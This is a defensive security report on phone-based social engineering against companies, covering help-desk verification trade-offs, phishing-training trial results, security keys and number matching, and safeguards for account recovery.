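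Marks and Spencer had prepared better than most companies. In the previous two or three years it had tripled its cybersecurity staff to 80 and doubled its cybersecurity spending. It had also rehearsed an attack, and had doubled its insurance cover the year before. Norman stressed that about 50,000 people work on the company's systems, including shop staff and contractors abroad, and that an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them. The company's old, closely connected systems then made it easier for the attacker to move around.

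Two days after the hearing, the National Crime Agency arrested four people over this attack and others on British retailers. In November 2025, Marks and Spencer reported that it had received £100 million from its insurers, a third of the loss it had originally estimated.

### Letting impostors in or locking employees out

Any check that a caller can fail will admit some impostors and turn away some real employees. Making the check stricter usually means admitting fewer impostors but turning away more employees. If a help desk refused every caller, no impostor would get through, but employees who lost their phones would be unable to work.

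A help desk that checks callers' identities can turn away many more real employees than impostors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's help desk takes 20,000 reset calls a year, 20 of them from impostors. A check that catches 95% of the impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of the real employees would stop 19 impostors and turn away about 400 employees.

| Illustrative year | Calls | Let through | Turned away |
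|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Real employees | 19,980 | about 19,580 | about 400 |

The identity check lets one impostor through and locks out about 400 employees. Although it sounds accurate, about 95% of the people it turns away are who they claim to be, because genuine callers far outnumber impostors.

A help desk agent experiences this differently from a security manager. If 20 agents share the work, each takes 1,000 calls a year, and on average one is from an impostor. Nearly everyone she refuses is a real colleague, who may be late for a meeting and may complain to her supervisor. When she lets an impostor in, the call ends pleasantly and she may never hear of it again. Over time she learns to be lenient, whatever the written procedure requires. The pressure is probably worse when a contractor runs the help desk, because the contractor gets the complaints about slow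 service while the client bears most of the loss from a break-in, though Clorox hopes a court will decide otherwise.

The case for strict checks looks stronger when lockouts are measured in dollars. If each wrong rejection costs $300 in lost work, the 400 lockouts cost $120,000 a year, or about $6,300 for each of the 19 impostors stopped. A stricter check might catch 99% of impostors and reject 5% of employees. It would admit one impostor every five years and lock out about 1,000 employees a year. The 600 extra lockouts would cost another $180,000 a year, and the check would stop an average of 0.8 more impostors a year, at about $225,000 for each additional one.

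That is a steep rise, but MGM lost about $100 million. On these numbers, the stricter check would pay for itself if at least one in 440 admitted impostors did damage on that scale. The real proportion is unknown. Companies rarely publicise an impostor who got a password and was thrown out an hour later, so the famous cases are a poor guide to the average one. A lockout could also cost far more than $300 if it affected a hospital doctor or the one engineer who can fix a broken system.

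The 95% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it applies to a single call by a typical impostor, and a caller whom one agent refuses can try another. If he has a 5% chance each time and nobody connects his calls, he is more likely than not to succeed by the fourteenth. At Clorox, the attacker allegedly called repeatedly on the same day and got help from an agent each time.

A caller's preparation matters even more than persistence. Asking for the manager's name will stop callers who haven't done any research, but hardly any who have. It will also stop a few real employees, such as a new hire whose team has just been reorganised. Adding more questions of this kind can therefore lock out more employees without catching many more of the prepared impostors. A company can avoid this trade-off only by asking for something that the real employee has and a stranger can't look up, or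 by keeping its strictest checks for the few accounts that an impostor could use to do the most harm.

MGM knew before the casino attacks that password resets were difficult. In an earlier interview found by The Stack, its then head of security said the password reset had been the biggest challenge in introducing Okta's MFA, and that the company had "learned the hard way".

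## What training employees changes

Most large employers train their staff to recognise deception, often because a regulator or insurer expects it. But in three large controlled trials, training changed the share of people who clicked on a simulated phishing email by less than two percentage points, and did not always reduce it. There is much less evidence on whether training helps against phone calls, which the attackers used to get into Twitter and probably MGM.

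Two of the three trials tested embedded training, in which a company sends its employees harmless phishing emails and shows anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake. Vendors sell this as a service, and many employees also take a general security course once a year.

### Three trials with a control group

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a trial that the university ETH Zurich ran with a large logistics, transport and finance company. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the hospital system UC San Diego Health, and *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes one at an American financial technology firm.

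| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Rozema and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 | 12,511 |
| Period | July 2019 to October 2020 | January to October 2023 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
| Simulated emails per person | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Training | Optional web page after a click | Web page after a click, in four versions | Compulsory course before the email, in two versions |
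| Control group | About half | About a fifth | 462 people |
| Click rate with training | About 0.9 points higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.7 points higher, within the range of chance |

The Zurich researchers were surprised that the half of the staff who could see the training page clicked more often, 3,593 times compared with 3,087 for the other half. The trained half also more often typed in a password or enabled a risky feature in an attachment. This may be because the page gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. Nobody had to read the page, so the trial is evidence only against that way of delivering training.

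*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain and others, found that employees learned as much from a later lesson as from an immediate one, and that rewards didn't help. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training produced a small improvement, but an email warning of the consequences of failing again worked just as well. Being reminded that phishing exists may matter more than the lesson itself.

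At San Diego, employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, presented as plain text or interactive questions. Together, the trained groups had about 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points in the click rate.

The choice of email made far more difference. A message about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. On the vacation email, all four trained groups did about as well as the control group. A company that reports a falling click rate may just have sent emails that were easier to spot, so it is important to have a control group.

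More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had started one and left. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because finishing the plain-text version had no such benefit. But the interactive version took more effort to finish, so the people who finished it may already have been more careful.

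The compulsory yearly security course made no measurable difference either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

The financial technology trial is weaker than its title suggests. The firm had to train nearly everyone to satisfy regulators, which left a control group of only 462. Of these, 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.5% of trained employees. Because the control group was so small, the margin of error on that difference is nearly three points either way. A large benefit is unlikely, but training could have helped as much as it did in San Diego without the trial detecting it.

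One result hinted that training helped. Harder emails generally fooled more people, but the increase was nine to ten percentage points smaller among trained employees than in the control group. However, trained employees also seemed to click more on the easy emails, and only a small part of an already small control group received each type of email.

An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), said that interactive exercises raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. Its abstract gives a sample of about 4,000. In the full sample, the increase was about 11%, too small to distinguish from chance. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that phishing simulations should be reported like medical trials, with a count of everyone who was assigned, dropped out or left the analysis. Rozema and Davis publish such figures,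 reporting that 89% of the people they recruited completed the trial, with similar shares in each group.

### The case for training

Defenders of training can fairly object that a page most people close within ten seconds is a poor test of it. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues studied a stricter programme at the 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company. Employees who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. Among about 1,300 employees, the share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% to about 4.2% over 12 months.

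This is the best academic evidence for training, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Its emails also varied in how convincing they were, from a fake delivery notice that fooled nobody to a fake notification from a project-management program that fooled 36% of recipients. The mix of emails could explain part of the fall.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the employees who fell for one email never fell for another, which they attribute to the immediate feedback. But the average email fooled only about 5% of recipients. Someone with a 5% chance of falling for each email would fall for none of the next five 77% of the time, even without training.

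*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. A better-designed lesson might help more.

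The increase almost disappeared when the page discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged the reader to report suspicious emails. This only brought clickers back to about where they would have been if they hadn't clicked. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click.

Much of the other evidence for training comes from companies that sell it. Tóth and colleagues compare their final click rate with an industry average of 4.1% from the training vendor KnowBe4. The vendor Hoxhunt (2026) announced that it had contributed to Verizon's yearly report for the second year running. Vendors have data on many more employers than any university does, but they have a reason to prefer numbers that improve with training. Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the San Diego researchers, asked in their talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through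 Scientific Lure Crafting* whether vendors should be the ones to collect and analyse the data.

### Reports and warnings

Training might get more employees to report phishing emails even if it doesn't stop them clicking, but the evidence is mixed. Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by DomainTools (2025), found that recently trained users reported about 21% of simulated phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. Those users weren't a random sample, and employers that train their staff often may also make reporting easier. When Rozema and Davis assigned employees to training at random, 9.7% of the trained employees reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the others.

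Reporting can be valuable even if training has no effect, because one quick report is enough for the company to start protecting everyone else. In the Zurich trial, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees used it more than 18,000 times in 15 months and exposed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company hadn't known about. They reported the simulated phishing emails so quickly that the company could have detected a new campaign within minutes, and they kept reporting throughout the trial.

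At the financial technology firm, half of all reports came within 21 minutes. Of the 17 simulated emails that were both reported and clicked, nine were reported first. In those cases the security team typically had about half an hour before anyone clicked, which is enough time to delete the email from other mailboxes only if a person or program acts on the report immediately.

Warnings reduced clicks far more than lessons did in Zurich. Some employees saw a short warning, placed above the simulated email, that it looked suspicious. They clicked about a third as often as employees who saw no warning, and a longer warning that listed the reasons did no better. A real email system can only warn about messages it detects as suspicious, so the benefit in practice would be smaller.

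Neither measure is easy to apply to phone calls. A call to Anna's personal mobile comes with no notice from her employer, and there is no button for reporting it. She can still tell the security team, which could protect the next colleague the caller tries.

### New employees

New employees seem easier to fool. During hiring periods at the European holding company, they made up less than 10% of the workforce and accounted for about 25% of the successful simulated attacks. A new employee was therefore at least three times as likely as an established one to fall for an email.

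Every new employee took an introductory course and had to get at least eight out of ten questions right before using the company's internal systems. A course can teach new employees what suspicious emails have in common, but in their first month they don't yet know who normally writes to them or what the IT department usually asks for. The callers who targeted new hires in 2020 took advantage of the same ignorance.

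The figure comes from one group of companies, and employees' age or type of job could explain part of it. In Zurich, 18- and 19-year-olds clicked the most, and employees who mainly used a single specialised program, such as the one at a shop counter, clicked more than office workers.

### Simulated calls and texts

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the median click rate in simulations was 40% higher by phone or text than by email. The full report puts the medians at 2% for phone or text and 1.4% for email, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Keepnet (2026), which supplied some of the phone and text data, sells training.

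The 2% figure comes from only 35 campaigns. PhishingBox, another training vendor, says the figure covers text messages, voice calls and emails that ask the recipient to call a number. A company can't use it to work out how many employees would give in to a live caller.

Verizon's researchers had trouble finding companies that simulate calls or texts. The training vendor NINJIO infers from this that almost nobody trains employees for the channel where attacks succeed more often. It also argues that the habits people learn for checking email don't automatically carry over to the phone. That is plausible, since an employee can take their time over an email, while a caller expects an answer right away. Still, training for calls might not work better than training for email has.

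Verizon still recommends training employees, and suggests on its website that attackers have moved to phones because people have become better at spotting phishing emails. The two medians can't establish either change, because they compare two channels in one year, not the same channel over time.

### One success in many tries

An attacker who wants to get into a company usually doesn't care which employee lets him in. Suppose each employee falls for a lure with probability *p*. She resists with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* employees decide independently, the chance that all of them resist is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one falls for it is:

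1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 100 employees and Verizon's phone median of 2%, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Chance that one person falls for it | Chance that at least one of 100 does | People to try for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (phone median) | 87% | 35 |
| 1.8% | 84% | 39 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 46 |
| 1.4% (email median) | 76% | 50 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 347 |

If training for phone calls worked as well as the San Diego training did for email, it would cut the attacker's chance of fooling each person from 2% to about 1.8%, and his chance of fooling at least one of 100 people from 87% to 84%. Even a cut to 1.5% per person, an excellent result for a training programme, would only raise the number of people he had to try for an even chance from 35 to 46.

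A tenfold reduction, from 2% to 0.2%, would make a real difference, but no trial has come close to that. Controls that work even when the employee believes the caller, such as phishing-resistant login, are a more realistic way to achieve it.

Verizon's medians may make companies look safer than they are. In the San Diego and financial technology trials, a typical email fooled about 10% of recipients. At that rate, if 100 employees receive an email, the chance that at least one of them clicks is above 99.9%.

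The formula also wrongly assumes that employees decide independently. Differences in susceptibility don't help the company much. If ten employees each had a 20% chance of falling for a lure and the other 90 had none, the average would still be 2%, and the attacker's chance of fooling at least one would be 89%. But repeated attempts on the same people would then gain the attacker less than the formula implies, because the 90 would still resist.

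Anything that affects everyone at once matters more. Suppose half of a caller's stories fool 4% of people and the other half fool nobody. The average is again 2%, but the caller's chance of at least one success in 100 tries with a single story falls to 49%. A company-wide warning could have a similar effect by making all the remaining employees suspicious at once.

A click also doesn't necessarily let an attacker in. In Zurich, 73% of clicks led to a more dangerous step, such as submitting a password. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, recipients clicked on about 12% of emails, but submitted a password in response to only 3% in the campaigns that asked for one. Even with a password, an attacker may need a second factor, and the account may not give access to anything worth stealing. If only a quarter of successful lures gave useful access, a 2% success rate would fall to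 0.5%, and an attacker who targeted 100 people would have a 39% chance of getting useful access at least once.

More tries also mean more chances for someone to report the attacker. University staff reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. By the same formula, at least one of 100 people would report an email more than 99% of the time. The attacker therefore needs someone to let him in before the first report reaches a security team that acts on it. He can reduce the risk of being reported by calling a few people a day, or by calling personal phones, where a suspicious employee may hang up without telling anyone.

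All of these numbers come from simulations, in which nobody tries very hard to deceive the employee. A simulated text is sent once, with no follow-up if it fails. A live caller can explain away a doubt, pretend to be annoyed or call back the next day with a better story, so the success rate of live calls could be well above 2%. It could also be lower, since some people who would tap a link without thinking would become suspicious if a stranger asked them for a code.

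## Login methods and recovery checks that stop these attacks

Training leaves the decision to the employee, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find someone who believes him. A login that requires a security key keeps him out even when the employee believes his call, opens his page and types her password. He then has to get around the key, usually through the process for adding or replacing one, so that process has to be about as strong as the key itself.

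### Why a false page gets nothing useful

Security keys and passkeys follow FIDO2, a set of standards that most current browsers and phones support. A passkey is usually a key stored on a phone or laptop, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

Anna enrols once for each site:

1. She logs in to her company's login site and asks to add a key.
2. Her device creates a new pair of keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and records the site's name with it.
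3. It sends the public key to the site, which stores it with her account.

Each later login works like this:

1. The site sends her browser a random challenge that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the name of the site it is really connected to. The page can't change this name, and neither can Anna.
3. Her device finds the private key for that name and waits for her to touch or unlock it.
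4. The device signs the challenge and the site's name together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the name is its own.

Leaving out a few minor fields, the device computes:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(site name) ‖ hash(challenge, page address))

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Only the device with the private key can produce the signature. If anyone alters the name or the challenge, the check fails.

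Suppose a caller sends Anna to a false page and she types in her password. He enters it on the real site, receives a real challenge and passes it to the page in her browser. If the false page requests a signature for the company's site, the browser blocks the request because the page's address doesn't belong to the company. If the page requests a signature for its own address, her device has no key for that address. The page could get her to create a new key, but the company would have no record of it. In each case, the attacker has her password but can't answer the challenge.

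NIST calls this method verifier name binding. It also recognises channel binding, which ties the signature to one encrypted connection. US government smart cards use channel binding. NIST considers it more secure because name binding relies on the certificates that websites use to prove their names. An attacker with a wrongly issued certificate might pass for the real site, though this is much harder than making a convincing phone call.

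A hardware security key never releases its private key. Many passkeys, however, sync between a person's devices through an online account. This helps if she loses a phone, but it gives attackers another account to target. Greenberg reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards this as a new risk that depends mainly on how well the owner protects the account. An employee may be syncing through a personal account her employer doesn't know about. Mandiant recommends hardware keys for people with privileged roles.

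### Twilio and Cloudflare, 2022

In July 2022, employees of Twilio and Cloudflare received text messages that led to fake Okta login pages. Twilio sells software for sending texts and making calls, and Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites. Some employees at both companies typed in their passwords. Cloudflare (2022) called the two attacks very similar and found evidence from the attacker's server that Twilio was also a target.

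Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of texts to current and former employees, supposedly from the IT department, about things like an expired password. The attackers used the stolen credentials to reach internal administrative tools. Twilio discovered the attackers on August 4 and last saw them active on August 9. It first counted about 125 affected customers and later 209, out of more than 270,000. The attackers also added their own devices to 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for one-time codes, which may have let them generate codes for those people's other accounts.

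At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received phishing texts in less than a minute, and three entered their passwords. The fake login page sent each password to the attacker immediately and was built to ask for a one-time code next. But Cloudflare requires a security key for every application and doesn't use one-time codes. Its logs recorded the attacker trying to log in with the correct passwords and failing without a key.

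The attacks on Cloudflare and Twilio are the closest thing to a natural experiment on security keys, though the companies differed in other ways. Cloudflare's employees began reporting the texts almost immediately. Its security team blocked the false site on company devices within about two minutes, and the hosting provider took the site down about half an hour later. Twilio's attackers seem to have had much more time.

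The failed logins are therefore better evidence than the difference in outcomes, because they show the key blocking an attacker who had the right password. Cloudflare finished resetting the stolen passwords 47 minutes after the first reports. Even this fast response might have been too late if its employees had used one-time codes, because an attacker can relay a code in seconds. Twilio didn't say which second factor its employees had, but it cited researchers who found that similar attacks collected one-time codes. It later gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees.

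A key wouldn't have stopped that page from sending a download of remote-access software to anyone who got past the login steps. No Cloudflare employee got that far, and the company said its other security software would have blocked the installation.

Google moved its staff to security keys before Cloudflare did, and Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that neither company had seen a successful phishing attack since making the change. Both companies sell security products, and the claim depends on what counts as phishing. Google lost some data in 2025 through the Salesforce calls, which didn't depend on defeating a key.

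### Number matching

Companies that can't yet give everyone keys can use number matching, which is cheaper. The login screen shows a number, and the employee must type it into the app on her phone to approve the login. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends number matching as an interim measure against MFA fatigue.

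Suppose an attacker with Anna's password tries to log in at two in the morning. Her phone prompts her to enter the number shown on his screen. She hasn't seen that number, so she can't approve the login half-asleep. Sending fifty more prompts gains him little, because each requires a new number.

An attacker who has an employee on the phone can get past number matching by telling them the number to enter. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) reports that callers can now change the fake page during the call to match whatever the real site has just requested. A prompt that would normally seem suspicious then looks like the next step in the caller's instructions.

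Number matching would have made the hour of repeated prompts at Uber nearly useless, but the attacker could have included the number in the WhatsApp message he said he sent.

Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), a guide to stopping Scattered Spider, gives number matching as an example of phishing-resistant MFA, but NIST doesn't count it as such. In stricter guidance from January 2026, Mandiant tells companies to remove push notifications as a login method.

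Refused login prompts are also a useful warning. The system normally sends a prompt only after someone enters the correct password, so if an employee refuses one they didn't request, somebody else probably knows their password. CISA advises companies to investigate these refusals, which costs much less than replacing everyone's login method.

### What remains open with a key

| Login method | Stops a SIM swap? | Stops repeated prompts? | Stops a live relay? | Stops a help-desk reset? |
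|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Code from an app | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Push approval | Yes | No | No | No |
| Push with number matching | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Security key or passkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

#### The weaker method next to the key

A company gets the protection in the last row only if it requires the key, because an attacker will choose a texted code if the login page also accepts one.

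Many companies have introduced passkeys without removing the alternatives. An April 2026 survey for the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkey standards, covered 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. FIDO Alliance (2026) reports that 68% had deployed passkeys for employees or were doing so, but 57% still relied on phishable methods for the main daily login. *The State of Passkeys* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) says the 57% figure applies even among organisations that have deployed passkeys.

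Another study found that 93% of organisations had at least started moving towards passkeys, but only 13% had deployed them at scale, according to Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*.

Login records show less use of phishing-resistant methods than managers report in surveys. In *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, Liu (2025) analysed billions of logins by employees and contractors of Okta's customers. The share of these users who used a phishing-resistant method during a month rose from 8.6% in January 2024 to 14.0% in January 2025. In January 2025, 93% still used a password for some logins and 15.3% used texted codes. The records are older than the surveys, so the share using phishing-resistant methods is probably higher now, and they cover only one provider's customers. The share also includes people who could still log in with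 a weaker method.

Official advice differs on how fast companies should move. CISA strongly encourages every organisation to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, which US federal agencies must use. The NCSC announced in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (April 2026) that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them. But Computer Weekly reports that the recommendation doesn't yet extend to business applications, because many organisations depend on old systems that can't use passkeys. Cloudflare dealt with this problem by putting a login gateway, which it also sells, in front of its own older applications.

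#### Adding the first key

An attacker who can't copy Anna's key may be able to add his own to her account. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes callers who, since April 2026, have been telling employees to register a new passkey. The employee sees a convincing copy of Microsoft's enrolment pages. Bordjiba thinks the attacker uses the employee's password and second factor to enter the real account and register his own passkey, while the fake pages keep her busy with meaningless steps.

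Microsoft then emails her that someone has added a passkey to her account. The email is genuine, but she is expecting it, so it seems to confirm the caller's story. The attacker can also give the passkey a name she will recognise. Okta, where Bordjiba works, hadn't directly observed these callers taking over a Microsoft account, so this last part is a reconstruction from the false pages.

NIST's rules alone might not prevent this. They require users to log in before adding a login method, either at the highest assurance level the account allows or at the new method's level if that is lower. If Anna so far has only a password and a code app, an attacker who relays her password and a code can meet that requirement.

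Okta recommends a stricter arrangement in which the company registers a physical key for each employee before she receives it, and she must use an existing key to add another. A caller then has no weak login to exploit at any stage, but the company has to buy and deliver the keys and make sure each one reaches the right person. Okta also describes a compromise in which new employees can use weaker methods for their first few days as long as they are on a trusted network, though new employees also seem the easiest to fool.

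#### Resetting a password during the call

Another group, active since at least June 2026, doesn't seem to need a fake page. According to Okta, it looks for organisations whose login pages offer a "forgot password" link and accept a phishable proof of identity. The caller phones an employee, starts a reset during the call and talks her into approving it. He can see which proofs the page accepts, and Okta warns that he will always pick the weakest. Okta advises companies to require a login before a password reset, or at least to allow resets only from known networks.

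#### After the login

A security key protects only the login. An employee can still approve a fake application or a stranger's device on a genuine page, and malware can copy the session token from their browser. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* lists token theft and voice phishing among the main methods used against cloud accounts in the second half of 2025.

A company can accept logins only from computers it manages. Mandiant recommends this, along with short sessions for any other devices. An attacker using a relay then fails unless his computer can pass as one of the company's. The rule is awkward for contractors and for people who use their own phones, and it doesn't help if the attacker is controlling Anna's work computer.

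Employees also need a way to verify callers. Okta reports that some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are testing an app feature that shows customers whether they are really on the phone with the company's staff. Employers could do the same for calls from IT. Until then, the simplest check is for employees to hang up and call the help desk themselves.

### Checks before a reset

The best way to protect account recovery is to reduce how often employees need it. Okta argues that employees with keys on two devices call the help desk much less often. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 35% of organisations that had deployed passkeys reported fewer password-reset requests.

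Some employees will still lose every login method they have, perhaps in one stolen bag. Mandiant, as quoted by The Stack, said the core weakness that Scattered Spider exploited was a help desk without "robust, non-transferable identity verification" for password resets. A manager's name is transferable because anyone who learns it can repeat it. The checks below are harder to pass on to a stranger, though none is perfect.

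In a call-back, the agent hangs up and rings Anna on a number the company already has, which takes a few minutes. Mandiant tells help desks never to reset a password over the phone without one, because a caller can fake the number the agent sees. The company also needs a second number for Anna in case she has lost her phone. If an attacker has carried out a SIM swap, the attacker will answer the call-back in her place. The number should come from a record that help-desk agents can't edit. An agent at Clorox allegedly changed the phone number that received an employee's codes, so a later call-back to that number would have reached the attacker.

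The agent can also ask Anna's manager to approve the reset. This works best if the manager speaks to Anna first, because he knows her and the agent doesn't. The check takes up the manager's time, and Anna could wait all night if he is asleep or on a plane. A busy manager may also approve the request without contacting her. If the agent asks by chat or email, an attacker who controls the manager's account can answer, so the agent should look up the manager's number and call him, and never use a number the caller provides.

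For periods of high risk, Mandiant recommends a live video call with the employee holding a government identity document next to their face. The help desk agent checks that the face matches the document and that the name matches the company's records. An impostor could pass both checks with a forged document that carries the employee's name and the impostor's photograph. Comparing the caller with the photograph on the employee's staff badge would expose the impostor, provided the company took that photograph itself. The video check also requires a working camera and a suitable document, and some employees will object to showing one to an outside contractor.

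Two checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose one impostor in ten can beat a call-back and one in ten can beat a manager's approval. If the two are unrelated, about one in a hundred will beat both. But if the help desk agent texts a code to an employee's mobile and then calls the same mobile, a single SIM swap defeats both checks. NIST applies the same reasoning to account recovery. To recover an account with MFA, a person needs two recovery codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a login method they still have, or a repeat of the original identity check.

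Help desks also get calls from people who claim to work for a supplier and want access or approval for an application. There is no employee to call back in that case. Mandiant advises ending the call and contacting the supplier's account manager using details already on file.

#### Cloned voices and faces

Voice cloning is a bigger threat to the manager's approval than to the first call, because the manager knows Anna's voice. An attacker doesn't need to clone it to deceive an agent who has never heard it. A manager who recognises the voice may feel certain and ask nothing else. He could instead ring Anna back, or ask about something only the two of them have discussed.

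NIST doesn't allow voice recognition for logins. It notes that faces aren't secret either, since anyone can take or find a picture of someone, and it requires automated face recognition systems to try to detect fakes.

Its targets show how much easier it is to reject a random stranger than a deliberate impostor. A system may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 strangers who make no effort to look like the employee, while the recommended limit for people who present a fake is just under 7%. A system could meet both targets and still accept deliberate impostors almost 700 times as often as random strangers.

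These numbers apply to software, and a help desk agent judging a face on a video call may well do worse. An attacker can also feed artificial video straight into the call instead of holding a picture up to a camera, so NIST recommends checking that the image comes from a genuine sensor. A help desk can hardly do this when the caller is on an unfamiliar computer because she says she has lost her own.

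Some companies use an outside service that examines the identity document and tests whether a live person is present. This is probably more reliable than an agent judging by eye, but the service will reject some real employees. A video call still stops an attacker who has only a list of personal details, which was apparently all that many attackers needed when they called help desks. But it shouldn't be the only check for an account that an attacker could use to bring down the company.

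#### Delays and alerts

A waiting period between the request and the reset gives the real account owner time to object. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits, since people should rarely need it. It also requires systems to support at least two contact addresses for each account and to send an alert after every recovery. The alert must go to all of the account's addresses, usually excluding postal ones, and explain how to report a reset the owner didn't request.

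Delaying every reset makes honest employees wait too. If 400 employees a year each lost four hours of work, the company would lose 1,600 hours. It could instead delay only unusual requests, such as a second reset on the same day or one from a new country, though an attacker who learned the rule would try to make their request look ordinary.

Anna may miss an alert because she is asleep or an attacker deletes it first, or she may ignore it because a caller told her to expect it. Sending a copy to her manager helps, and Mandiant suggests including a picture of the caller from the video check. A manager who sees a stranger's face can report the call even if the agent noticed nothing wrong.

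Clorox's procedure also relied on the help-desk agent to send the alerts. Software that blocks a reset until the agent has recorded a call-back, and then sends the alert emails automatically, would make both steps harder for a busy agent to skip.

#### Administrators in person

The strictest rule bars remote resets of administrator accounts. Mandiant advises against self-service resets for these accounts and suggests that employees who can't make a video call may have to appear in person. *Incidents impacting retailers*, the NCSC advice that Ellison and Whitehouse wrote after the 2025 attacks on British retailers, recommends that companies review help-desk resets, particularly for accounts with extra privileges.

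This is practical because there are few such accounts. A company with 40 administrators who each lose all their keys once every four years would need about ten visits a year. An administrator who lives far away could go to another office, where a colleague who knows her confirms her identity. The only person who can repair a failed system could get locked out at night, so the company needs at least two people who can do each important task and spare keys in a safe.

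Deciding who counts as an administrator is harder. The rule should cover help-desk agents, because anyone who takes over an agent's account may be able to reset everyone else's. It should also cover people who can change phone numbers in the staff records, since the call-back relies on those numbers. If the company leaves out either group, an attacker can take over one of that group's less protected accounts and use it to get past the checks on other accounts.

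## Why the cheap methods still work

In 2022, security keys kept an attacker with valid passwords out of Cloudflare. In August 2023, the US government published the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice to replace texted codes with phishing-resistant login. Attackers hit MGM a month later, and the board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites that September's attacks as a sign that the advice was timely.

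Companies could therefore have known what to do. The attacks continue mainly because attempts are very cheap for attackers, and the people who could make them harder often save time or money by changing nothing.

### The cost of getting in

Suppose an attacker has chosen a company and is comparing ways in. A try by one route costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If he keeps trying until he gets in, he needs 1/*p* tries on average, so his average cost per entry is:

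*c* / *p*

An attacker who cares only about money takes the route where this number is lowest. The figures below are invented, but they show how large the gap between routes can be.

| Route | Cost of a try | Chance of success | Average cost per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call to an employee | $500 | 5% | $10,000 |
| New exploit | $500,000 | 80% | $625,000 |

The $500 for each call covers research, the caller's time and a share of the fake login page. The $500,000 buys a way to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Calls remain cheaper per success as long as at least one in 1,250 succeeds (500/625,000, or 0.08%).

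A company can therefore make calls much less successful without driving the attacker to another method. If training cut the success rate by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, the cost of each break-in would rise from $10,000 to about $11,100. If another measure cut the rate from 5% to 0.5%, the cost would be $100,000, still less than a sixth of the exploit's price.

The attacker also needs only one cheap route. Suppose the company buys security keys for thousands of employees, and calls that depend on a live relay stop working. If a $500 call to the help desk still has a 4% chance of getting a key replaced, an entry costs the attacker $12,500 on average, a quarter more than before.

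#### Why exploits still lead the counts

Exploits start more break-ins than calls do, even though they cost much more, partly because an attacker can use the same exploit many times. If he tries the $500,000 exploit on 63 companies that run the same software, it costs him about $7,900 per company.

Old software flaws take even less work to exploit, because somebody has already worked out how to use them and the attacker only has to find companies that haven't installed the fix. When the groups studied by the Cyber Safety Review Board got in through software flaws, the flaws were well known and fixes were available. Many companies are slow to install fixes. Verizon looked at flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, and found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose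 from 32 days to 43.

An attacker who will take any victim can search the internet for unpatched servers, but one who wants a particular company may find its servers up to date. Calling an employee or the help desk is then probably the easiest way in.

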